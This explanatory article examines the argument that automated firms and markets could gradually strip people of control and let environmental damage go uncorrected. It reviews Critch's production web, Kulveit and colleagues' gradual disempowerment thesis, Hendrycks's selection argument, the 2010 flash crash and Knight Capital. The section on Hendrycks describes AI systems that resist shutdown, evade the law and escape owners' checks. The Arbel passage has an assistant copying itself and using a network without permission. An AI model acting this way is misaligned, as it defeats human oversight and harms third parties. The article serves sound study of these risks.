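# Whether automated economic systems could erode human control and degrade the environment

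## What is being claimed, and where does the claim come from?

An automated economic system is a market, firm or supply chain in which software makes decisions such as pricing, trading, hiring or investing without a person approving each one. Algorithms already trade shares, recommend products and plan deliveries. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, computer scientists and political scientists have asked where the spread of such systems could lead. Some have concluded that people could lose the ability to steer the economy and the institutions around it, and that their environment could deteriorate because nobody would still have the power to correct the damage. This could happen without any machine seizing power, through the combined effect of firms, governments and individuals each doing what suits them at the time.

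The claim is a chain of five links:

1. **Decisions pass to machines.** Firms that let software decide outcompete firms that wait for a person.
2. **Income and wealth pass to owners.** As machines replace workers, less of national income goes to wages and more to whoever owns the machines.
3. **Governments need citizens less.** A state that can tax machine-made profits and automate its offices and its army has less reason to listen to the people it governs.
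4. **Environmental costs go uncorrected.** Pollution is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. Correcting it takes a public with some leverage over firms and governments.
5. **The losses feed one another.** Wealth buys political influence, for instance, and political influence protects wealth.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A country could automate most of its firms, tax the owners heavily and share out the proceeds, and a narrow oligarchy could keep its rivers clean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in an AI catastrophe scenario does not automatically support the whole pathway.

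### Control as distinct from welfare

Human control here means people's ability, individually or together, to change an outcome they do not want, including by reversing an earlier decision. Reversal matters most, since a town that hands its bus timetable to an algorithm has given up little if it can take the timetable back next year. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the opposite case, in which people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves and have no alternative to it. The system could stop them from undoing it, and nearly everyone acting in the world, by then mostly machines, would not want it undone. At some point, he said, the changes can no longer be rolled back.

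Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and of any realistic means of restoring it. They say this could happen even while people survive and prosper. They don't count delegation alone as disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, a replacement for the machine, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The careers charity 80,000 Hours notes in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that some versions could even look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems managing a society in which people flourish.

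Reasonable people disagree, as a matter of values, about whether to object to such a utopia. But income, life expectancy and air quality do not show whether people are in control. Incomes and lifespans could rise even after people lost control, and voters who choose a policy that causes poverty or pollution can still have the power to reverse it.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The claim concerns a type of risk that the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe helped to define. In 2019, most discussion of AI dangers divided them into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse happens when a person uses a working system unethically, such as by making a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic video) to disrupt politics. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot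 and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structure, for harm that arises from the incentives and setting in which people use a technology.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system of 1914 as an example of structural risk. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped turn a crisis of largely defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case is more useful as an illustration of structural risk than as proof that it occurred.

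They identify structural risk by asking what would happen if a single agent behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent a car crash, and a deterred forger makes no deepfake. But when the cause is structural, the level of risk stays about the same, because the next person in the same position faces the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

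The categories overlap in practice. Investigators found that an Uber test car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident, but these pressures contributed to it, so it was also a structural failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accordingly speak of a structural "perspective", and they already mention monopolistic markets and the displacement of workers as harms it would help identify.

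Each step in the argument that automation leads to a loss of human control depends on how the economic system is structured, rather than on how any particular software behaves. The argument is therefore hard to refute with examples of software that works as intended, and also hard to confirm, because no single incident would count as an instance of the process it describes.

### How the idea developed

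The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the claim that had little to do with automated firms. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential into groups, including sudden "bangs" and slow "whimpers". One whimper was that evolutionary development might erode humanity's potential or even its core values. He wrote that this could take a long time, but that near-term choices might decide whether it starts, and that it could prove impossible to stop once under way. A companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, explored how everything people value could disappear without a cataclysm. The 2002 paper treats ecological destruction as a separate danger, under "crunches", in which civilization collapses and cannot recover. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs.

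Scott Alexander applied the slow version to economics in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent buys one of the cars. Software then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive, each time for sound commercial reasons. An algorithm-run fund buys the shares, and other automated firms become the customers. Output keeps growing, but no human purpose remains in either production or consumption. In the simplest case, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade with each other indefinitely.

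Alexander doubted much of this himself. He thought a closed loop could form only by accident, because companies are created to sell to people or to other companies that do. He also suggested, with a question mark, that humans should remain "the stockholders of last resort". He still worried that if a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from any human customer, and each firm departs slightly from what its buyer wants, the small departures could add up to a large one. But he did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would arrive before anyone had built an economy around lesser machines.

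Three years later, in *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that a slow-rolling catastrophe, in which machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure, was more realistic than the stock image of a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. Later authors cite the post as a forerunner of gradual loss of control, but it is an imperfect one, because Christiano wrote in the comments that the slow phase could look brief to an onlooker and that a robot takeover follows shortly afterwards in his scenario. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that a halfway state would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse it would go on to lose nearly all control.

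Both parts of the claim appear in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a report by two Berkeley computer scientists. *TASRA* classifies large-scale AI harms by who is accountable for them. Its first type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm for which nobody in particular is accountable, and the report cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for this idea. It illustrates this type with a story about a "production web" of automated companies that come to trade mainly with one another. At first, average quality of life improves in almost every country. By the end, the companies are depleting farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, the climate has suffered too, and people cannot agree on when or how to stop them. The story is fiction, meant to show how such a risk could play out, and it contains no estimate of how likely any step is.

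### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They hypothesize that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in each. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Christiano had described what would happen if engineers failed to make AI systems do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think that success would not be enough, because each system could follow its instructions while the overall result moved away from what people want. They make six claims.

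The argument starts from the claim that markets, governments and other large social systems are currently fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, but that nothing makes this automatic. The claim is empirical, and hedged to allow for cases where these systems don't give people what they want. 80,000 Hours names wars and harmful pollution as exceptions, but accepts the claim on balance because populations have grown, become richer and lived longer.

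Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions serve people by distinguishing explicit from implicit alignment. Explicit alignment consists of deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or buying in line with one's values. Implicit alignment comes from institutions' need for human work and cooperation. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the buyers have money to spend because somebody needs their work too. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. The researchers consider implicit alignment the more significant kind in the economy and perhaps in the state, and say it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.

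The claim about what has kept institutions under human control is empirical in principle, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe the case that matters most, a state that doesn't need human work. The nearest substitute offered is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' work. But rentier states still need human police and officials.

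The third claim is a forecast that if institutions rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of alignment will weaken, and what institutions produce may drift from what people want. For example, unions would lose leverage if employers could use AI instead of workers, and harmful industries that once struggled to recruit could staff themselves easily. The forecast depends on AI replacing people on a very large scale. Kulveit and colleagues' reason to expect this is that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. The forecast also depends on the account of implicit alignment being right. If laws and habits have done more to keep governments responsive than their dependence on people has, automation would do less harm than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

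Their fourth claim is that social systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The first part is an observation and is not in much doubt. They cite recommendation algorithms that have made online content more addictive. The extent to which more capable AI would widen the gap between what is rewarded and what is good for people is a forecast.

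The fifth claim is that the systems depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads to others. The example given is the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign, which used economic power to shape both government policy and public attitudes. This kind of influence is observable today, but the claim that it would do more harm than good as AI spreads is a forecast. The tobacco case is evidence both for and against that forecast, since many governments eventually restricted the industry.

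The last claim is entirely a forecast. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people end up unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but do not quantify it.

They describe two degrees of this outcome. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but remain well off. The share of national income paid for work falls towards zero, but people live comfortably on investments, redistribution or a basic income while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. For culture, they draw a parallel with many Indigenous peoples of North America today, whose art and knowledge are in some ways more vibrant and widely available than ever, but who are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy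 that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because supplying food and housing to people is no longer profitable.

Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative form as an enormous loss of human potential. 80,000 Hours lists as one reason for doubt that such a future might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. A shrinking share is not obviously a disaster by itself. Most individuals today have almost no say over the world economy, but they are protected because large numbers of people acting together can still force change. The relative form becomes serious when people lose that ability.

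The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a different contrast in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, between decisive risk, in which an abrupt large-scale event ends humanity or ruins its prospects, and accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Gradual disempowerment is slow, like accumulative risk, but it requires neither a trigger nor a collapse, and the economy could keep growing throughout.

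### Where the environment comes in

Kulveit and colleagues say little about the environment. They treat nature mostly as a stock of scarce land, energy and raw materials for which people and machines compete. They mention pollution and resource depletion only in a passage quoted from Critch. In 2024, Critch gave an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, through pollution, depletion, armed conflict or all three. This figure is Critch's personal belief, not the output of a model.

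The environmental link therefore comes mostly from other authors and has weaker support. Alexander wrote that an automated corporation would pave over the Amazon for profit, as human corporations already do, and would find loopholes in any law against it. Critch and Russell compare their story to one real case, the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many places.

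A more careful version of the argument follows from the six claims, although Kulveit and colleagues do not develop it. Polluting is often profitable, so software that pursues profit more effectively may also pollute more, and the people exposed to that pollution would have less power to object through their votes, wages and purchases. Neither step guarantees that total damage grows. An automated firm also saves fuel when fuel is expensive, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe count better monitoring of ecosystems and better-designed energy systems among AI's likely benefits. They also cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a case where governments contained a structural harm. However, those governments depended on their citizens' work and taxes, and the chemical companies that they had to restrain were run by people.

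## Why would competing firms hand decisions to machines?

The chain starts with an ordinary business decision. Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives for firms to hand work and authority to AI. Three of them could apply even where AI makes no better decisions than a person.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and resource use, so a firm that insists on strict human oversight would fall behind its competitors and might fail. This pushes firms to let machines approve decisions as well as prepare them. For example, if software drafts a wholesaler's purchase orders in a second but a manager still signs each one, the signature becomes the slowest step, and the wholesaler has a reason to drop it.

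Software is also easier to copy than human skill. Training a skilled buyer takes years, but a firm can run another copy of a purchasing program at any hour and in any country, paying only for the computing. This gives investors a reason to prefer firms that can expand without hiring.

Gaps in regulation widen the difference in cost between staff and software. An employer owes its staff a minimum wage and safe conditions, and must pay payroll taxes such as social security contributions, but owes nothing similar for software. Kulveit and colleagues overstate this difference when they say that AI systems operate in a "regulatory vacuum", since a firm that breaks a contract generally has to answer for it whether a person or a program made the decision.

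The remaining incentive arises because people stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. A hospital that thinks software will soon read its scans has less reason to train radiologists, and students have less reason to enter the field. The hospital then has fewer people who can do the work, so it needs the software sooner. This matters a lot for human control, because people can take a decision back only if someone still knows how to make it. A shortage of radiologists would raise their pay and draw some students back, but training them would take years.

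Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong these incentives are. The incentives are plausible reasons to expect firms to delegate, and how much firms delegate depends on what they stand to gain or lose.

### Two firms that would both rather wait

Suppose two freight companies compete for the same customers, and each must decide whether to let software set prices and accept contracts without a manager's approval. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions, using invented numbers.

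| | Firm B keeps managers in charge | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps managers in charge** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **Firm A delegates** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If only one firm delegates decisions to machines, it answers customers in seconds and takes business from its rival. If both delegate, neither gains customers from the other, and both pay for mistakes that a manager would have caught. Firm A earns more by delegating whatever Firm B does: 4 instead of 3 if B does not delegate, and 2 instead of 1 if B does. The same is true for B, so both delegate and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if neither did.

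Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms could agree to hold back, but each would profit from breaking the agreement, and competition law may forbid rivals from making one.

The result assumes that two delegating firms earn less than two cautious ones. If software cut costs enough for both to earn 5 by delegating, there would be no dilemma. Customers may also gain when firms lose, because some of the lost profit reaches them as lower prices. Markets often benefit buyers this way, by forcing sellers to compete when they would rather not. The table therefore shows how firms could end up delegating against their own wishes, but showing that the public loses as a result requires a further argument.

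Governments can get caught in the same kind of contest. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) describes a loop in which AI companies cut corners on safety to stay ahead of competitors, while states invest in AI because they fear rival states, and the public money intensifies the commercial race. Governments in a hurry buy from the leading companies and become dependent on a small group of suppliers. The paper is conceptual. It sorts structural risks into those that begin with social conditions, those that begin with an AI system, and feedback loops between the two. It proposes simulations to test how the loops behave but does not measure how strong they are.

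### How quickly delegating firms could take over

Delegation could spread even if no manager ever changed her mind. It would be enough for delegating firms to grow faster than the rest.

Say that firms with people in charge grow at a rate g each year and delegating firms grow at g + s, so that s is the advantage from delegating. Pick a unit of output at random. The odds that it came from a delegating firm are the delegating firms' output divided by everyone else's, and they change over time as follows:

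odds after t years = starting odds × e^(st)

Here e is the constant 2.718. The general growth rate g cancels out, so a booming economy and a stagnant one would shift at the same speed. For delegating firms to go from 10% of output to 90%, the odds must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, so the shift takes about 4.39/s years. That is about 22 years with an advantage of 0.20 a year, 88 years with 0.05, and 880 years with 0.005.

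These values of s are illustrations, and the speed of the shift depends on the true value. If keeping a person in charge reduces a firm's growth by half a percentage point, society has centuries to respond and could easily afford to subsidise the cautious firms. If it reduces growth by twenty points, most of the change happens within one career. The formula also assumes that firms never switch between human and machine control. In practice, managers copy successful rivals, which would speed up the shift, while firms in protected markets could keep people in charge indefinitely.

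### The production web

Output from delegating firms could still go to human customers. Andrew Critch's production web adds a reason why it might stop doing so. He first told the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly.
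2. Firms that do without it fall behind. One developer produces a version that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software.
3. Heavily automated firms negotiate and close deals faster, and they begin to trade mainly with one another.
4. The group comes to include materials, property, construction and utility companies, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. It can now keep running without supplies from any firm outside it.
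5. The firms tire of waiting for banks and switch to digital currencies, which removes the paper trail that auditors relied on. Their goods are so cheap that antitrust law, which looks for harm to consumers, offers no case against them.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. By the time they are sure, too many basic needs depend on the firms for anyone to shut them down.

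The third step separates this story from ordinary automation. In their later analysis, Critch and Russell distinguish the pressure to work faster inside a firm from the pressure to choose fast trading partners. An automated supplier would lose less time dealing with a customer that has its own software than with one that takes two days to answer an offer. A firm could therefore lose business because it keeps people in charge, even if its products were as good and as cheap as its competitors'.

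Critch retold the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose significance. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. He infers that fixing or closing one company would change little, and that reducing the competitive pressure itself may be more useful. He admits that nobody has worked out how much pressure would be tolerable.

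The variations make his idea clear, but they are weak evidence that real economies would behave this way, since the same author chose all the endings. The later steps also need more support than the earlier ones. Competition gives firms a reason to produce efficiently, but it does not explain why their owners would stop receiving the proceeds, or why software that faithfully served those owners would keep expanding factories while the owners ran out of drinking water. The software's objectives are part of the explanation. In the 2021 version, its real objectives are opaque settings that developers tuned to produce good business results in the early years. In the 2023 version, it learned by imitating human executives and pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Both versions assume that people gave the software a target that only partly matched what they wanted.

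### What measured targets leave out

Christiano's *What failure looks like* centres on this mismatch. Machine learning works by trying many actions and keeping those that score well, so it helps most with goals that somebody can score. It is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them work out what is true, and easier to train it to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Christiano thought companies would come to deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, which would eventually mean manipulating consumers. He expected people to notice the early failures and patch them, but thought the patches would rely on further measurements with the same weakness.

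Economists had studied a similar problem in human workers. In a 1991 paper on jobs with several tasks, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked what happens when an employer can measure only some of what it wants. For example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores could neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

In a simple example of the model, a builder is willing to work 10 hours for a flat wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. The customer needs both, so the value of the job is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care. Under the flat wage, the builder splits the time evenly, as asked, and the job is worth 5 × 5 = 25. The customer then adds a bonus for speed, the only thing she can measure. The builder now works 12 hours, all of them on speed, and the job is worth 12 × 0 = 0. Holmström and Milgrom showed that in a case like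 this, where the unmeasured task is essential and time spent on one task leaves less for the other, the employer does best to offer no bonus.

A flat wage works because people do a fair amount of decent work without being specifically rewarded for it. Software does the unmeasured part of a job only as far as its training or instructions lead it to. If developers train it on quarterly profit alone, its training doesn't directly reward courtesy, the long-term health of suppliers or reducing smoke from the chimney. Developers can also train for other qualities, and a program that reads every customer complaint may let a firm measure things it used to guess at. More capable software could therefore shrink the unmeasured part of a job as well as exploit it. Christiano's argument requires exploitation to grow faster than measurement improves, and neither his examples nor the 1991 model shows that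 it will.

Kilian adds that a system's past decisions can become the data for its next ones. He gives the example of intelligence agencies, which collect far more than their analysts can read. If software picks what the analysts read, their reports reflect its choices, and those reports then guide what it picks next. Kilian expects the range of options to narrow until it is unclear whether the government or the software is setting priorities. He presents this as likely, not as something already observed.

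### Would selection favour selfish machines?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) claims that competition will shape the character of AI systems as well as their number. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three because companies adapt them to different tasks, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others.

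Hendrycks then considers which variants of these systems would spread. Software instructed never to break the law has fewer options than a rival's software that only avoids getting caught. Systems that are hard to switch off will outlast those that are easy to. Owners check the outputs carefully at first, but after months without a correction they drop the checks to save money. He concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

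Hendrycks compares two game-playing programs as historical evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and could also master Go, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. The comparison does show developers giving up transparency for performance, but they did so knowingly, and neither program was selfish in the everyday sense.

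In this argument, "selfish" describes any behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word to systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Software could do either while following its owner's instructions exactly. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming than it sounds.

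The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild, because evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. Breeders can choose to breed the docile and obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich say it is unclear that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AI, because the people selecting the systems want ones that serve them. Boudry still grants, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and that it would work in software as well as in living things.

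The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of evolution, offers a way to compare the two sides. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. The first comes from some variants growing faster than others. If the trait is "delegates decisions" and p is the share of output from delegating firms, this part equals s × p × (1 − p) a year, which gives the same odds formula as before. The second comes from changes made within each line of descent, such as a developer rewriting the next version. Hendrycks expects the first part to dominate, especially once AI systems design their own successors. Boudry and Friederich emphasise how much people control both parts, since they decide what to buy as well as what to build.

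The domestication argument is a good reply to the fear that AI systems will turn on their owners. It is a weaker reply to the worry about delegation, because the breeders are firms that want profit, and a system that obeys its firm can still harm other people. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators could eventually help to settle which view is closer to the truth.

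### What could hold firms back

Legal liability could change the freight companies' choice. Suppose each expects to pay an extra 1.5 million a year in damages if it delegates. If its rival keeps its managers, a company earns 2.5 million by delegating, down from 4 million, and 3 million by keeping its own. If its rival delegates, it earns 0.5 million by delegating too and 1 million by keeping its managers. Keeping managers is the better choice in both cases, and would be for any expected cost above 1 million.

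Courts may struggle to impose such a cost. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' AI systems, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the programs no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the plan.

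Arbel and his co-authors propose an "algorithmic corporation", run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to the owners, and it would pay damages from its own assets. They expect badly run algorithmic corporations to lose their money and disappear, leaving the ones that take care to obey the law. Hendrycks predicts the opposite outcome from much the same mechanism. Which outcome occurs depends on whether breaking the law is profitable. The proposal is untested, and because it would give software formal authority to manage companies, it could make delegation both safer and more common.

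Costly mistakes should discourage firms from delegating decisions to software even when no court would hold them liable, but only if managers anticipate the mistakes. Suppose that software saves a firm 4 million a year but carries a 5% yearly chance of an error that costs 100 million. Delegation then loses the firm 1 million a year on average. Yet about 60% of such firms would go ten years without such an error, and would spend those years undercutting their more careful rivals. Small, frequent errors discourage delegation more, since a firm whose software misquotes prices every day will soon bring back its sales staff.

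Some customers will pay to deal with a person, as in a restaurant or a therapist's office. This preference protects some jobs, but it keeps people in control mainly where customers can see who is deciding. Someone who chooses a café for its barista doesn't know whether a person or a program ordered the milk. The production web consists almost entirely of firms that sell to other firms, and those buyers are likely to have the weakest preference for dealing with a person.

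A dominant company can also move slowly, because no rival is waiting to take its customers. Hendrycks's optimistic scenario relies on this. In it, one well-funded laboratory sells its AI at a reasonable price, which discourages others from developing their own, and its trustworthy researchers shape the character of most advanced systems. He considers this scenario highly improbable. Market power doesn't guarantee restraint either, since a monopolist may still delegate decisions to save on wages, and everyone else has to hope that it uses its position well.

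Rules can restrain all competitors at once, so a company that obeys them loses little to its rivals. Food and drug regulation is one precedent. Small amounts of lead in food can gradually cause mental harm without being noticeable in any single meal, so shoppers cannot punish the seller. Critch and Russell point out that the US Food and Drug Administration deals with such risks by testing and classifying products and by making shops and pharmacies keep legible records. Critch also cites policy research that found historical races towards higher standards and predicts that competition will have different effects in different industries.

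Food rules are easier to enforce because food has to enter the country where people eat it. An automated firm that sells advice or designs could move to wherever the rules are loosest, as in Critch's version, where countries with little regulation boom. Kilian describes how restraint can fail when it rests only on shared expectations. He writes that all parties considered unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable before Germany adopted it in the First World War, and that once one side had used it, the others followed. Nobody had power over the navies comparable to a food inspector's power to close a factory.

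## What has happened to control in markets already run by algorithms?

Financial firms have let software place trades for decades, and many online shops, airlines and petrol stations now let it set prices. These markets show what happens to human control after firms delegate. The CFTC (2019), which regulates US futures markets, found that the share of volume from trades with automated systems on both sides grew over six years.

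Markets run by algorithms can be opaque in three ways. A company may keep its software secret for commercial reasons, even though its own engineers understand it. A model may be unreadable even to its developers, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training rather than from written rules. Programs may also interact too fast, or in too large a number, for anyone to follow. Each problem needs a different remedy. A court can order a company to open its files, but that helps little if nobody can interpret the model inside them. Open files and readable code would still not give a person time to intervene in a price collapse that lasts four minutes.

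### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a fund company that Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used an algorithm programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the company could instead have arranged one large sale or had a trader manage the order.

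This rule used high volume as a sign that there were many buyers. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 1,800 in the next, and if 100,000 did, it would aim to sell 9,000. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the fund's contracts and resold them to one another. In about 14 seconds they traded some 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

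Staff of the CFTC and of the SEC, which regulates share trading, reconstructed the afternoon in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010):

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts selling. |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls about 5%. |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level early that day. The exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds. |
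| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices steady and soon begin to recover. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 individual shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it started. |

Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Firms required to quote prices all day had met that duty with absurd quotes they never expected anyone to accept. People watching their screens could not rely on what they saw, because the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were running 5 to 20 seconds late, or more (ForexLive, 2010).

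Regulators put the fund's order at the centre of their account. CME, which runs the E-mini exchange, disputed this, saying that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% while it was being filled. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines the high-frequency traders' part using records of every trade from more than 15,000 accounts. The 16 accounts classed as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. Their trading followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by getting their trades in ahead of slower participants.

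So the busiest programs were trading as they did on any other day. The fund knew its own selling rule, which fits in one sentence. The 36-minute event was hard to understand because so many interactions happened so quickly, and regulators needed almost five months to explain it.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a fault in its own software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, which split customers' orders into smaller ones, but left the code on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function again.

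In July 2012, a technician copied a new program to seven of the company's eight order-routing servers and missed the last one. The program used the same switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function that had lost its means of stopping. On 1 August, the seven updated servers therefore worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg.

From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

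Senior staff could see a huge position building up in one account, but they couldn't tell where the trades came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. Engineers then removed the new program from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight's staff could read all of this code, and according to the SEC, double-checking the installation could have revealed the missed server. Because the system traded so quickly, this ordinary lapse lost the company about $10 million a minute. Staff could have disconnected the system at any time, but Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so. One of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies, so the company knew how to build one. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement of the market access rule,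 which covers brokers' controls over the orders they send.

### Halts and limits

Regulators and exchanges rely mainly on circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far, and pre-trade controls, which block bad orders before they reach the market.

The five-second pause in E-mini trading was a circuit breaker designed to interrupt a chain reaction of sell orders. Many investors leave instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each of those sales can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. When such a chain would have moved the E-mini price by more than six index points, the exchange's computer suspended trading. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading restarted. Five seconds is too short for people to discuss anything, so the exchange kept control through a rule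 that people had written in advance.

After the crash, the SEC banned the absurd quotes and introduced price bands for individual shares. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities industry's trade body, SIFMA, explains that each band is centred on the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $100 and its band is 5%, it can trade only between $95 and $105.

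Brokers run pre-trade controls. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that look erroneous or duplicated, or that would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Most of the rule had been in force for a year when Knight failed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

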